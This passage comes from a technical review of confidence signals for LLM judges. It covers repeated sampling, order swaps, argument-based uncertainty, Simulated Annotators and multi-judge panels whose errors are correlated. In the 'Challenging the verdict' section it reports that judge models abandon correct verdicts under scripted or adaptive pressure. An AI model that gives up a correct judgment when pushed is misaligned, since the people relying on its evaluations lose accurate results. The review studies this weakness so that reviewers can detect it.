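$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_v n_v, \qquad c = \frac{n_{\hat{v}}}{n}$$

On a yes-or-no question, the agreement rate across five calls can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. Ten calls allow six values, from 0.5 to 1.0. A review queue ordered by agreement across five calls therefore has large groups of tied items, and the largest is usually the group at 1.0.

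The values are also noisy. If the judge answers "pass" with probability $p$ on each call, the share of passes in $n$ calls has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.8$ and five calls this is 0.18, and halving it takes 20 calls. All five calls would agree on about a third of such items, making them indistinguishable from items on which the judge always gives the same verdict. The majority share is also too high on average, because it always counts whichever verdict was more common in the sample. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would have a mean confidence of 0.69 with five calls and 0.62 with ten.

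More calls shrink that bias, which should make a judge look less confident. But *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports that overconfidence tended to grow with the number of calls, and that ECE was lowest at ten calls for most models. Although the cause is unclear, the result gives little reason to make more than ten.

If the judge answers without reasoning, repeated sampling at temperature 1 only estimates the verdict's token probability, which one call with log-probabilities returns exactly. At other temperatures, the share of calls returning a verdict can differ from that probability. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds, so a judge with a 0.70 probability of "pass" would return it in 84% of calls. Repeated calls are worth paying for when the interface doesn't provide log-probabilities, or when the judge reasons first and different reasoning can lead to different verdicts.

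The cost grows in proportion to $n$. Li and colleagues report a price of about $12 per 1,000 verdicts for GPT-6 Astra, so judging a million items would cost about $12,000 with one call per item and $120,000 with ten. The extra calls improve the verdict as well as providing a confidence. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs was more accurate than a single run on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat even the best of the three. Turning sampling off made the ratings repeatable but less accurate.

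### Mistakes that repeat

The majority share estimates how often the judge repeats the same verdict, averaged over the reasoning it might have written. It doesn't measure how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge makes 200 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and on 120 of them it misreads the rubric in the same way on every call. Those 120 errors have a confidence of 1.0 whether the judge is called five times or 500. More calls make the confidence estimates more precise for the other 80 errors.

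Agreement may be a less reliable signal with a stronger model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) drew 265,000 samples on two sets of hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement was a poorer signal for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident and no more accurate. The study tested question answering, but a judge that repeats the same wrong verdicts would have the same problem.

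In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared nine human raters with two judges small enough to run locally. A version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Each rater scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
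| Correlation with mean human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over human score, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores. The difference in absolute error is clear, although the two correlations have wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them explains little of the gap. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were 23 points too high on average, which repeated calls would not reveal.

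If scores were queued for review by their agreement across three calls to LLaMA-3-8B, 292 of the 300 would tie for the highest agreement, and reviewers would start with the other eight. Tiwari does not report the judges' temperature, and a low setting could account for much of this consistency. The study also compares judges with one another and doesn't show whether the few unstable scores were worse than the stable ones, as they would need to be for the queue to work.

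### How often judges change their verdicts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The study's flip rate is the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict, so it equals one minus the sampling consistency. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, so a single call matched the judge's most common verdict about 86% of the time.

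The instability was concentrated in a few questions. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions above 20%. This is encouraging for a review queue because reviewers can start with those questions. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so verdicts on an ordinary workload are probably more stable.

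The majority verdicts of the two judges agreed on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. This is not directly comparable with the 86%, which is how often a single call matched the majority of 50 calls. Two single calls to the same judge would agree less often, on roughly 80% of questions by Yagubyan's figures. The gap between asking the same judge again and asking a different one is therefore smaller than the 10 points between 86% and 76%.

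Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers across calls, so the flips reflect both sampling noise and sensitivity to position. At temperature 0 the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical variation in OpenAI's servers, but answer order could also have caused them if it still varied in that test.

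On average, three calls were enough for a 90% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 calls, and 11 were enough for 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and 50 calls did not reach 95%. Yagubyan counts the mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but the study has no human labels for these questions, so a mismatch shows only that the judge departed from its usual verdict. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 calls for every item and 20 to 50 for borderline ones. A team with human reviewers can mostly skip the extra calls, since it can send an item to a reviewer when the first few calls disagree.

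*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer models on 14 tasks, such as spotting toxic or AI-written text. The researchers mostly picked borderline items and ran the models at temperature 0 where the interface allowed it. Each model judged an item ten times with an identical prompt, and ten times with a random 64-character string added and an instruction to ignore it. The researchers used random strings instead of paraphrases because rewording a safety policy can change what it forbids. Another test presented two opposing arguments in both orders. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

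| Judge | Identical prompt | Random string | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% |

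The random string changed more verdicts than plain repetition for every model, though often only slightly. Half of the tasks used a scale from 1 to 5, where only changes of at least two points counted, so the judges changed their exact scores more often than the table shows.

### Challenging the verdict

The Meta researchers also disputed the verdicts, for example by claiming that an expert or three independent reviewers disagreed. Scripted challenges over ten turns changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Challenges from another language model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed 62% to 91%. Stability under repetition did not guarantee stability under challenge, since Claude 4.6 Opus changed about 2% of its verdicts in the tests above and 44% under sustained pressure.

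On the datasets with reference labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the right answer, and 70% did so under adaptive pressure. A system should therefore not adopt a new verdict just because the judge changed its answer under pressure. Whether a verdict changes when challenged may still work as a confidence signal. With two labels, a change moves away from the right answer only if the original verdict was right, so about 56% to 63% of the verdicts that changed under scripted pressure were originally right. This is approximate because the data include five-point scales. If the verdicts that didn't change were right more often than that, a change would be a good reason to send the item to a person and keep the original verdict until then.

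Repeating a call and challenging a verdict lead a judge to change its answer on some of the same items. The correlation between the two kinds of instability averaged 0.42 in absolute value, so a challenge may find doubtful items that repetition misses. People also disagree more about these items. On WildGuard, a dataset of safety judgments, when a judge was told that other reviewers disagreed, it changed 37.0% of its yes-or-no verdicts on items where human annotators had split and 26.6% on items where they had been unanimous. None of these tests measures how well a change of verdict identifies the judge's errors.

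### Swapping the order of two answers

Repeating one prompt can't reveal a judge's preference for the first position. A judge that always picks the first answer returns the same verdict on every call, so it gets a confidence of 1.0. Swapping the order of the answers reveals the preference, because the judge then picks the other answer.

*SCOPE* (2026) starts from $\bar{p}$, the probability that answer A is better averaged over both orders, and turns it into an uncertainty score with the binary entropy:

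$$s = -\bigl[\bar{p} \ln \bar{p} + (1 - \bar{p}) \ln (1 - \bar{p})\bigr]$$

The score is highest, at 0.69, when $\bar{p}$ is 0.5. The earlier pair with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30, which average 0.60, scores 0.67. Because entropy falls steadily as $\bar{p}$ moves away from 0.5, it ranks items by uncertainty exactly as the larger of $\bar{p}$ and $1 - \bar{p}$ does. A pair where A gets 0.60 in both orders also scores 0.67, although only the pair with 0.90 and 0.30 shows a strong position effect. A team can tell them apart by recording the gap between the two orders as a separate signal.

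Without token probabilities, swapping the order of the two answers shows only whether the judge's two verdicts agree. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, eight judges gave contradictory verdicts after a swap in 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the most stable judge did so in 24.4%. At these rates, reviewing every contradiction would mean reviewing about a quarter to a third of the items, and the remaining items would be tied, with no way to rank them for further review.

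Some of those contradictions would have appeared without a swap, since two identical calls can also differ. A swap rate is therefore hard to interpret without a repeat rate for comparison. In *Jagged Judges*, for five of the nine models, swapping the order changed fewer verdicts than repeating the same prompt did, so those models showed no position effect beyond noise.

Rewording the judge's prompt can also change the verdict. When Yagubyan did this without changing the prompt's meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Language Model Council* (2024) combined all these sources of variation. Each judge saw a pair five times with the original prompt and five times with a trivial rewording, then repeated the ten calls with the answers swapped. Twenty calls per pair is too many for most workloads, but smaller sets of calls can also be split between the two orders. Six calls split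 evenly cost the same as six in one order, and they can catch position errors that a single order would miss.

### Making the judge argue for every option

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, vary the prompt by giving the judge its own arguments. For each of $n$ possible verdicts, the judge first writes an assessment on the assumption that this verdict is correct. The method then inserts each assessment into the original task and records the probability of every verdict. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of verdict $i$ after the argument for verdict $j$, the average for verdict $i$ is

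$$u_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

Suppose a judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.98 after arguing for a pass and 0.86 after arguing for a fail. The average is 0.92, and "pass" remains likely even after the judge argues against it. If the second probability is instead 0.04, the average is 0.51, because the probability changes with the argument the judge has just read. Wagner and colleagues label a verdict "low uncertainty" when only the average for the judge's original verdict reaches a threshold.

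The method takes $n$ calls for the arguments and $n^2$ for the probabilities, or 6 calls for a yes-or-no verdict and 30 for a five-point scale. If each label is a single token and the interface returns enough alternatives, one call per argument can supply all the probabilities, which reduces the total for a five-point scale to 10. The method needs log-probabilities, even though the paper's title includes "black-box". A team without them could sample a verdict after each argument instead.

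With Llama-3-70B as the judge on TruthfulQA, accuracy was 78% overall, 91% for low-uncertainty verdicts and 50% for high-uncertainty ones, so about two-thirds of the verdicts must have been labeled low-uncertainty. On Feedback Collection, a set of answers rated from 1 to 5, overall accuracy was only 40%. The low-uncertainty verdicts were all correct but made up less than 10% of the total. On news summaries, the label was almost no use for this judge, with accuracy of 26% for low-uncertainty verdicts and 24% for high-uncertainty ones.

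Wagner and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each dataset and model, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse. A two-level label is also poorly suited to ordering a review queue, and they suggest deriving a continuous score from the same probabilities. The largest $u_i$ could serve as that score, though they did not test it.

### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues vary the prompt with examples from different people. Their method, Simulated Annotators, takes $N$ human annotators and $K$ items that each has labelled. For each annotator, the prompt shows those $K$ items with that person's choices and asks the model to predict the same person's choice on the new item. The confidence is the largest average probability:

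$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p\bigl(y \mid x;\, (x_{1,j}, y_{1,j}), \dots, (x_{K,j}, y_{K,j})\bigr)$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to example $x_{i,j}$, and the verdict is the $y$ with the largest average. With $K = N = 5$, the judge makes five calls with five examples in each. If the probabilities of answer A under the five prompts are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.68. Counting verdicts would give 0.6. Averaging probabilities produces few ties, but the method requires log-probabilities and some labelled items.

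Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' labels to test whether imitating individual people matters. One version gave each example the majority label, so the five prompts differed only in which examples they showed. Another assigned the labels at random. They report GPT-4-turbo results on AlpacaEval, which compares chat assistants' replies, and TL;DR, which compares summaries.

| Labels in the examples | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
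|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Majority | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Individual annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

On AlpacaEval, random labels produced most of the gain in AUROC. The token probability from one call without examples had an AUROC of 0.642, and random labels account for 0.063 of the total gain of 0.081, or 78%. On TL;DR, the same baseline was 0.731, and random labels added only 0.003 of the 0.024 gained. Random labels produced most of the improvement in calibration on both datasets, about three-quarters of the fall in ECE on TL;DR and 85% on AlpacaEval. Averaging over varied prompts probably pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle whatever the labels are, which improves calibration on both datasets but does not necessarily move errors down the confidence ranking.

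The case for modelling individual people is even weaker. Using individual labels instead of majority labels raised AUROC by 0.005 on AlpacaEval and did not raise it on TL;DR, although it did improve ECE. A team with one label per item can therefore use the majority version and lose little.

Even the random-label version mixes the effect of variation with the effect of worked examples. The examples in its prompts show the model what kind of item to expect and how to answer, and a single call without examples doesn't provide this information. Five calls with the same examples, or five rewordings without any, would separate the two effects.

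Resampling alone performed worse than Simulated Annotators in the one comparison Jung and colleagues offer. They had Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, write 20 reasoning traces per item and averaged the verdict probabilities that followed. This gave an AUROC of 0.527 on AlpacaEval and 0.637 on TL;DR. Simulated Annotators reached 0.632 and 0.654 with five calls and no written reasoning, though it had the advantage of labelled examples.

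Adding more simulated annotators helps only a little. Jung and colleagues used them in a system that consults cheaper judges first and aims for 85% agreement with people. They tested it on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot replies. With one simulated annotator, and so no averaging, the system accepted 60.9% of verdicts at 0.66 times the cost of a single GPT-4 call per item. With five, it accepted 63.2% at 2.85 times that cost.

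## Agreement between different judges

Calling the same judge repeatedly can't expose a mistake it makes every time, but a different model may not make that mistake. A judge ensemble, or panel, is a group of different judge models that each give a verdict on the same item, and their agreement can serve as a confidence signal. The main weakness of this signal is that different models share many mistakes, so agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. Disagreement still leads reviewers to a good share of the errors.

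### How a panel produces a score

The simplest panel score is the vote share, which has the same formula as sampling consistency, with different judges in place of repeated calls. If the judges give numerical scores, the standard deviation of those scores measures their disagreement. If they give a probability for each label, a team can average them:

$$\bar{p}(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(v)$$

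Suppose three judges give "pass" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.10. A majority vote gives a pass with a vote share of 0.67, but the mean probability of a pass is only 0.42, which gives a fail with a confidence of 0.58. A judge with extreme probabilities can outweigh the others in this average, so the judges need calibrating first. Similarly, if disagreement is measured by the spread of scores, a judge that always scores two points below the others adds disagreement to every item, which makes the doubtful ones harder to pick out. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores removes this constant offset.

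A panel also needs a rule for its verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) offer majority, weighted, unanimous and any-vote rules in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading against rubrics, and recommend human review when the judges' agreement is low. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept SQL code only when every judge does. A further model can weigh the votes, as in the fusion method that Tian, Han and colleagues tested. A team can also keep one main judge and use a second only to check it.

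### The original case for panels

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for using a panel of models instead of GPT-4, then the usual judge, because GPT-4 was expensive and judges tended to favour answers from their own model. Their panel combined three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows agreement with human graders on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

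| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the quality of its members, since the best member alone did about as well as the full panel. GPT-4's prompt also affected the gap, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

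Pooling helped more with bias. When the judges scored several models on harder HotpotQA questions, the gap between the panel's scores and the human scores varied less from model to model (standard deviation 2.2 points) than it did for any single judge. This helps rank models fairly, but Verga and colleagues did not test whether the panel's verdicts were more likely to be wrong when its judges disagreed.

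### How many votes a panel is worth

Let $e_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ is wrong about an item and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean of $n$ such votes is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\bigl[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\bigr] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

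The mean of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as precise as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The panel is worth $n$ votes when $\rho = 0$ and one vote when $\rho = 1$. As the panel grows, the number of votes it is worth approaches $1/\rho$. For nine judges to be worth two votes, $1 + 8\rho$ must equal 4.5, so $\rho$ is 0.4375. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

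*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses this formula, with $\rho$ as the average correlation between two judges' errors. Its panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item, and 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench. In the MNLI and SNLI parts, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two explanations.

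| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The prediction in the last row accounts for each judge's own error pattern and for some items being harder than others, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, though a team without labels wouldn't know which member was best. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

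Some of these shared errors are debatable. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But the correlation was highest on RewardBench, where the reference labels don't come from this kind of vote.

Adding judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three ChaosNLI tasks and found that they amounted to 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the judges' vote shares with the split among the 100 human annotators. The judges matched that split about as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, and 3.4 to 3.8 people on the other two tasks. A 90% vote share from a large panel is therefore poor evidence that 90% of people would agree.

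### Errors that no judge disputes

In one example, three judges each give a wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of items, and exactly two are wrong on $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8$, or 9.6%. If instead all three are wrong together on 10% of items and err independently, at a rate of 11.1%, on the rest, each judge is still wrong 20% of the time. But all three are now wrong on about 10.1% of items, and exactly two are wrong on about 3.0%.

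| Per 1,000 items | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Split votes | 480 | 267 |
| Wrong majority verdicts | 104 | 131 |
| Wrong verdicts with a split vote | 96 | 30 |
| Wrong verdicts that are unanimous | 8 | 101 |
| Share of wrong verdicts that are unanimous | 8% | 77% |

A rule that sends every split vote to human review would find 96 of the 104 errors in the first case but only 30 of the 131 in the second. Reviewers would miss the other 101 errors unless they also checked some unanimous verdicts.

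The error correlation in the second case is 0.44, the same as Kohli found on RewardBench. But the correlation doesn't determine how many errors are unanimous, and this example is extreme because the judges share their failures completely. Kohli reports the MNLI panel's accuracy for each pattern of votes, from which we can count its errors:

| Judges who chose the panel's verdict | Items | Errors |
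|---|---|---|
| 9 | 319 | 29 |
| 8 | 178 | 38 |
| 7 | 159 | 56 |
| 6 | 176 | 68 |
| 5 | 145 | 77 |
| 3 or 4 | 23 | 12 |

The judges were unanimous on only 29 of the 280 errors, about 10%. That is far more than independent judges would produce, but the other 90% of errors were still in split votes. Because 681 of the 1,000 votes were split, a team would have to rank them for review. Ranking by vote share gives an AUROC of about 0.72. Reviewing the 168 items on which at most five judges agreed would find 89 errors, while reviewing the same number at random would find about 47. The number of effective votes measures the precision of an average, not how well the panel ranks items, so a panel with two effective votes can still produce a useful review queue.

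Smaller panels leave more errors undisputed. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three cheap open-weight models graded 1,000 olympiad-style proofs that experts had also graded. The reported precision and recall imply that the majority vote passed 107 proofs the experts had failed, 45 of them (42%) unanimously. The other 62 were among the 108 proofs that passed by two votes to one. Reviewing those 108, about a quarter of all passes, would therefore find 58% of the wrongly passed proofs.

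A test with only two judges gave similar results. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small model phi4-mini agreed on 80% of 874 items on Indian financial regulation. A human adjudicator sided with phi4-mini in 43% of the 174 disputes, or about 75 errors by Gemini. The adjudicator also rejected the shared verdict on 11% of a sample of 64 items where the judges agreed, which suggests about 76 more errors among all the items they agreed on. Reviewing the disputes, a fifth of the items, would therefore find about half of Gemini's errors. The sample of agreed items is small, so the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

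Judges can also agree for reasons unrelated to being right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning and agreed much more closely than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance). Each judge's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the humans' average. But the humans barely agreed with one another, so their average is a noisy standard, which would weaken the correlation even for a good judge.

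### Confident errors and stronger judges

A second judge would be most useful on errors the first judge is sure about, because a review queue that starts with the least confident judgments reaches those last. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with JEV, which returns only label probabilities and writes out no reasoning, so one might expect its mistakes to differ from those of ordinary LLM judges. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with mostly ordered rating scales and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same items.

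On JEV's most confident errors, the three judges gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of JEV's, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, estimated from how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For Decider, Perplexity's open reproduction of JEV, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A second opinion from one of these judges would therefore have left almost all of JEV's most confident errors undisputed.

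The labels may explain part of this overlap. Six of the seven datasets had several raters per item, and in those datasets the raters had disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors, so some of those errors may have been defensible verdicts.

More accurate judges don't necessarily have more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Five much weaker open-weight models had an average accuracy of 66%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20, and they were equivalent to 2.77 independent votes.

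### Choosing a second judge

Drawing a panel's judges from different model families, as is usually advised, has little effect on the correlation between them. In Kohli's MNLI test, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and averaged 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench, the correlation averaged 0.42 across providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

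Combining strong and weak judges looks more promising. The error correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one averaged 0.07, and adding the five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the panel from 1.88 to 3.83 effective votes. But under this formula, adding uninformative judges can also raise the count. A judge that decides by coin toss has errors uncorrelated with any other judge's, so adding three of them to the GPT, Claude and Grok panel would raise it from 1.41 to about 3.8 effective votes.

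Accuracy is a better test. Hossain and colleagues write that the mixed panel had the highest majority accuracy of the combinations they tried. Their results support this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where the panel reached 71.3%, but not on RewardBench, where it reached 91.5% and the combination of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

A review queue also has to limit false alarms. In the example below, the main judge is right on 92% of pairs, and the two possible second judges have accuracies and correlations like those in this study. The shares are calculated from these figures.

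| Second judge | Items in dispute | Main judge's errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, error correlation 0.56 | 6.5% | 40% |
| 66% accurate, error correlation 0.07 | 35% | 55% |

If reviewers can check 6.5% of the items, checking those the accurate judge disputes would find 40% of the errors. The weaker judge disputes far more items than they could check, and a random selection of those would contain only about 10% of the errors. If reviewers can check 35% of the items, the accurate judge would still do slightly better (58% of the errors against 55%), provided they used their remaining checks on random undisputed items. A team choosing a second judge should therefore consider how many errors reviewers would find by checking its disagreements within the planned review budget, as well as the error correlation.

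Some weaker judges improve a panel. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced up to two of them. In all eight tests, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and had more varied errors. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items. But a very weak judge can make a panel less accurate. In *Autorubric*, Gemini-3-Flash alone matched 60.4% of the reference labels, while a majority vote of Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and LLaMA-3.1-8B matched 57.1%. LLaMA-3.1-8B alone matched only 19.4%.

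### Cost compared with repeated calls

Calling three similarly priced judges once each costs about as much as calling one of them three times. In Grayzel's study, grading 200 proofs cost $1.73 with the three-judge panel and $0.96 with three calls to its cheapest member. A single pass with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $32.45.

Calling several different judges provides more independent evidence than calling one judge repeatedly, for a similar price. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated calls to one judge. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky response pairs, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five calls to a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to barely more than one independent vote, and five calls to a MiniMax judge to 1.3 to 1.4.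 Five different judges with Kohli's RewardBench correlation would be equivalent to 1.8, though this comparison is rough because the datasets differ. Yang and colleagues also found that mixed panels were less accurate than they would be if the judges' errors were independent, but they report no correlation for these panels.

Different models can also disagree where repeated calls to one model would agree. The majority verdicts of Yagubyan's two GPT judges, for example, differed on about a quarter of questions.

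Calling the second judge only on doubtful items reduces the cost further. A team that calls it on the least confident fifth of verdicts pays a fifth of the full price. The results for JEV suggest that skipping the more confident verdicts loses little error detection. On each of the seven datasets, the LLM judges repeated JEV's errors most often in its highest confidence band, at rates of 81% to 93%. Their disagreement is therefore more likely to reveal an error when JEV is unsure.

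Rao and Callison-Burch used recorded verdicts to simulate a system that keeps JEV's verdict when its confidence is high and uses an LLM judge's verdict otherwise. On seven of nine datasets, the system matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. With LLM judges from the vendors' cheaper tiers, it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the test items. Because the LLM judge's verdict replaced JEV's, the simulation doesn't show how many errors people would find by reviewing the items on which the two disagreed.

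## Direct comparisons of how well each signal finds the judge's errors

Several studies have compared two or more confidence signals on the same test, and no signal was best in all of them. In a 2024 test, token probability was better than stated confidence at finding a judge's errors. In a 2026 test of seven open-weight models, the two ranked errors about equally well, and agreement across repeated calls did worse. The probabilities stated by some of the strongest recent models rank those models' errors better than any signal did in either test. Many papers use expected calibration error (ECE) as their main metric, but it often ranks the signals differently from AUROC.

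### GPT-4-turbo and two weaker judges

Jung and colleagues had three models choose the better of two texts and checked the choices against the majority choice of human annotators. They compared the probability of the verdict, the single number the judge stated as its confidence, and Simulated Annotators, which averages the verdict probabilities from five prompts with labelled examples.

| Judge | Signal | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
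|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| | Simulated Annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Token probability | 0.293 | 0.581 | 0.228 | 0.653 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.306 | 0.505 | 0.211 | 0.607 |
| | Simulated Annotators | 0.058 | 0.632 | 0.043 | 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.306 | 0.613 |
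| | Stated confidence | 0.414 | 0.490 | 0.335 | 0.578 |
| | Simulated Annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.103 | 0.654 |

For GPT-4-turbo, token probability and stated confidence had almost the same ECE on both datasets. The judge was right on 72.4% of the AlpacaEval pairs, so if confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, both signals averaged about 0.94 and were too high by about the same amount. Token probability was much better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, but a team comparing the signals by ECE alone would have missed this difference.

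According to the formula that links AUROC to error recall, reviewers would find 60% of GPT-4-turbo's AlpacaEval errors using token probability and 54% using stated confidence, averaged over every review budget from 0% to 100%. They would find 66% using Simulated Annotators and 50% using random selection.

Token probability had the higher AUROC in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, both signals scored below 0.5, so a reviewer would have done better by picking verdicts to review at random. Simulated Annotators raised Mistral-7B's AUROC to 0.632, about the same as GPT-4-turbo's with token probability, so on this dataset changing how confidence was computed helped about as much as changing the judge.

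Token probability and stated confidence can be compared more cleanly with each other than with Simulated Annotators. Both signals apply to the same verdicts, as their identical accuracy shows. Simulated Annotators also changes the verdict, and it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on AlpacaEval from 61.8% to 68.4%. Its AUROC is therefore measured on a different, smaller set of errors. It also used labelled examples, which the other two signals did not.

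### Seven models grading students' answers

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared all three signals a single judge can supply: token probability, stated confidence and agreement across five calls. Their judges were open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, and each decided whether a student's response satisfied one rubric item. The responses came from RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (short school science answers) and Beetle (short electronics answers).

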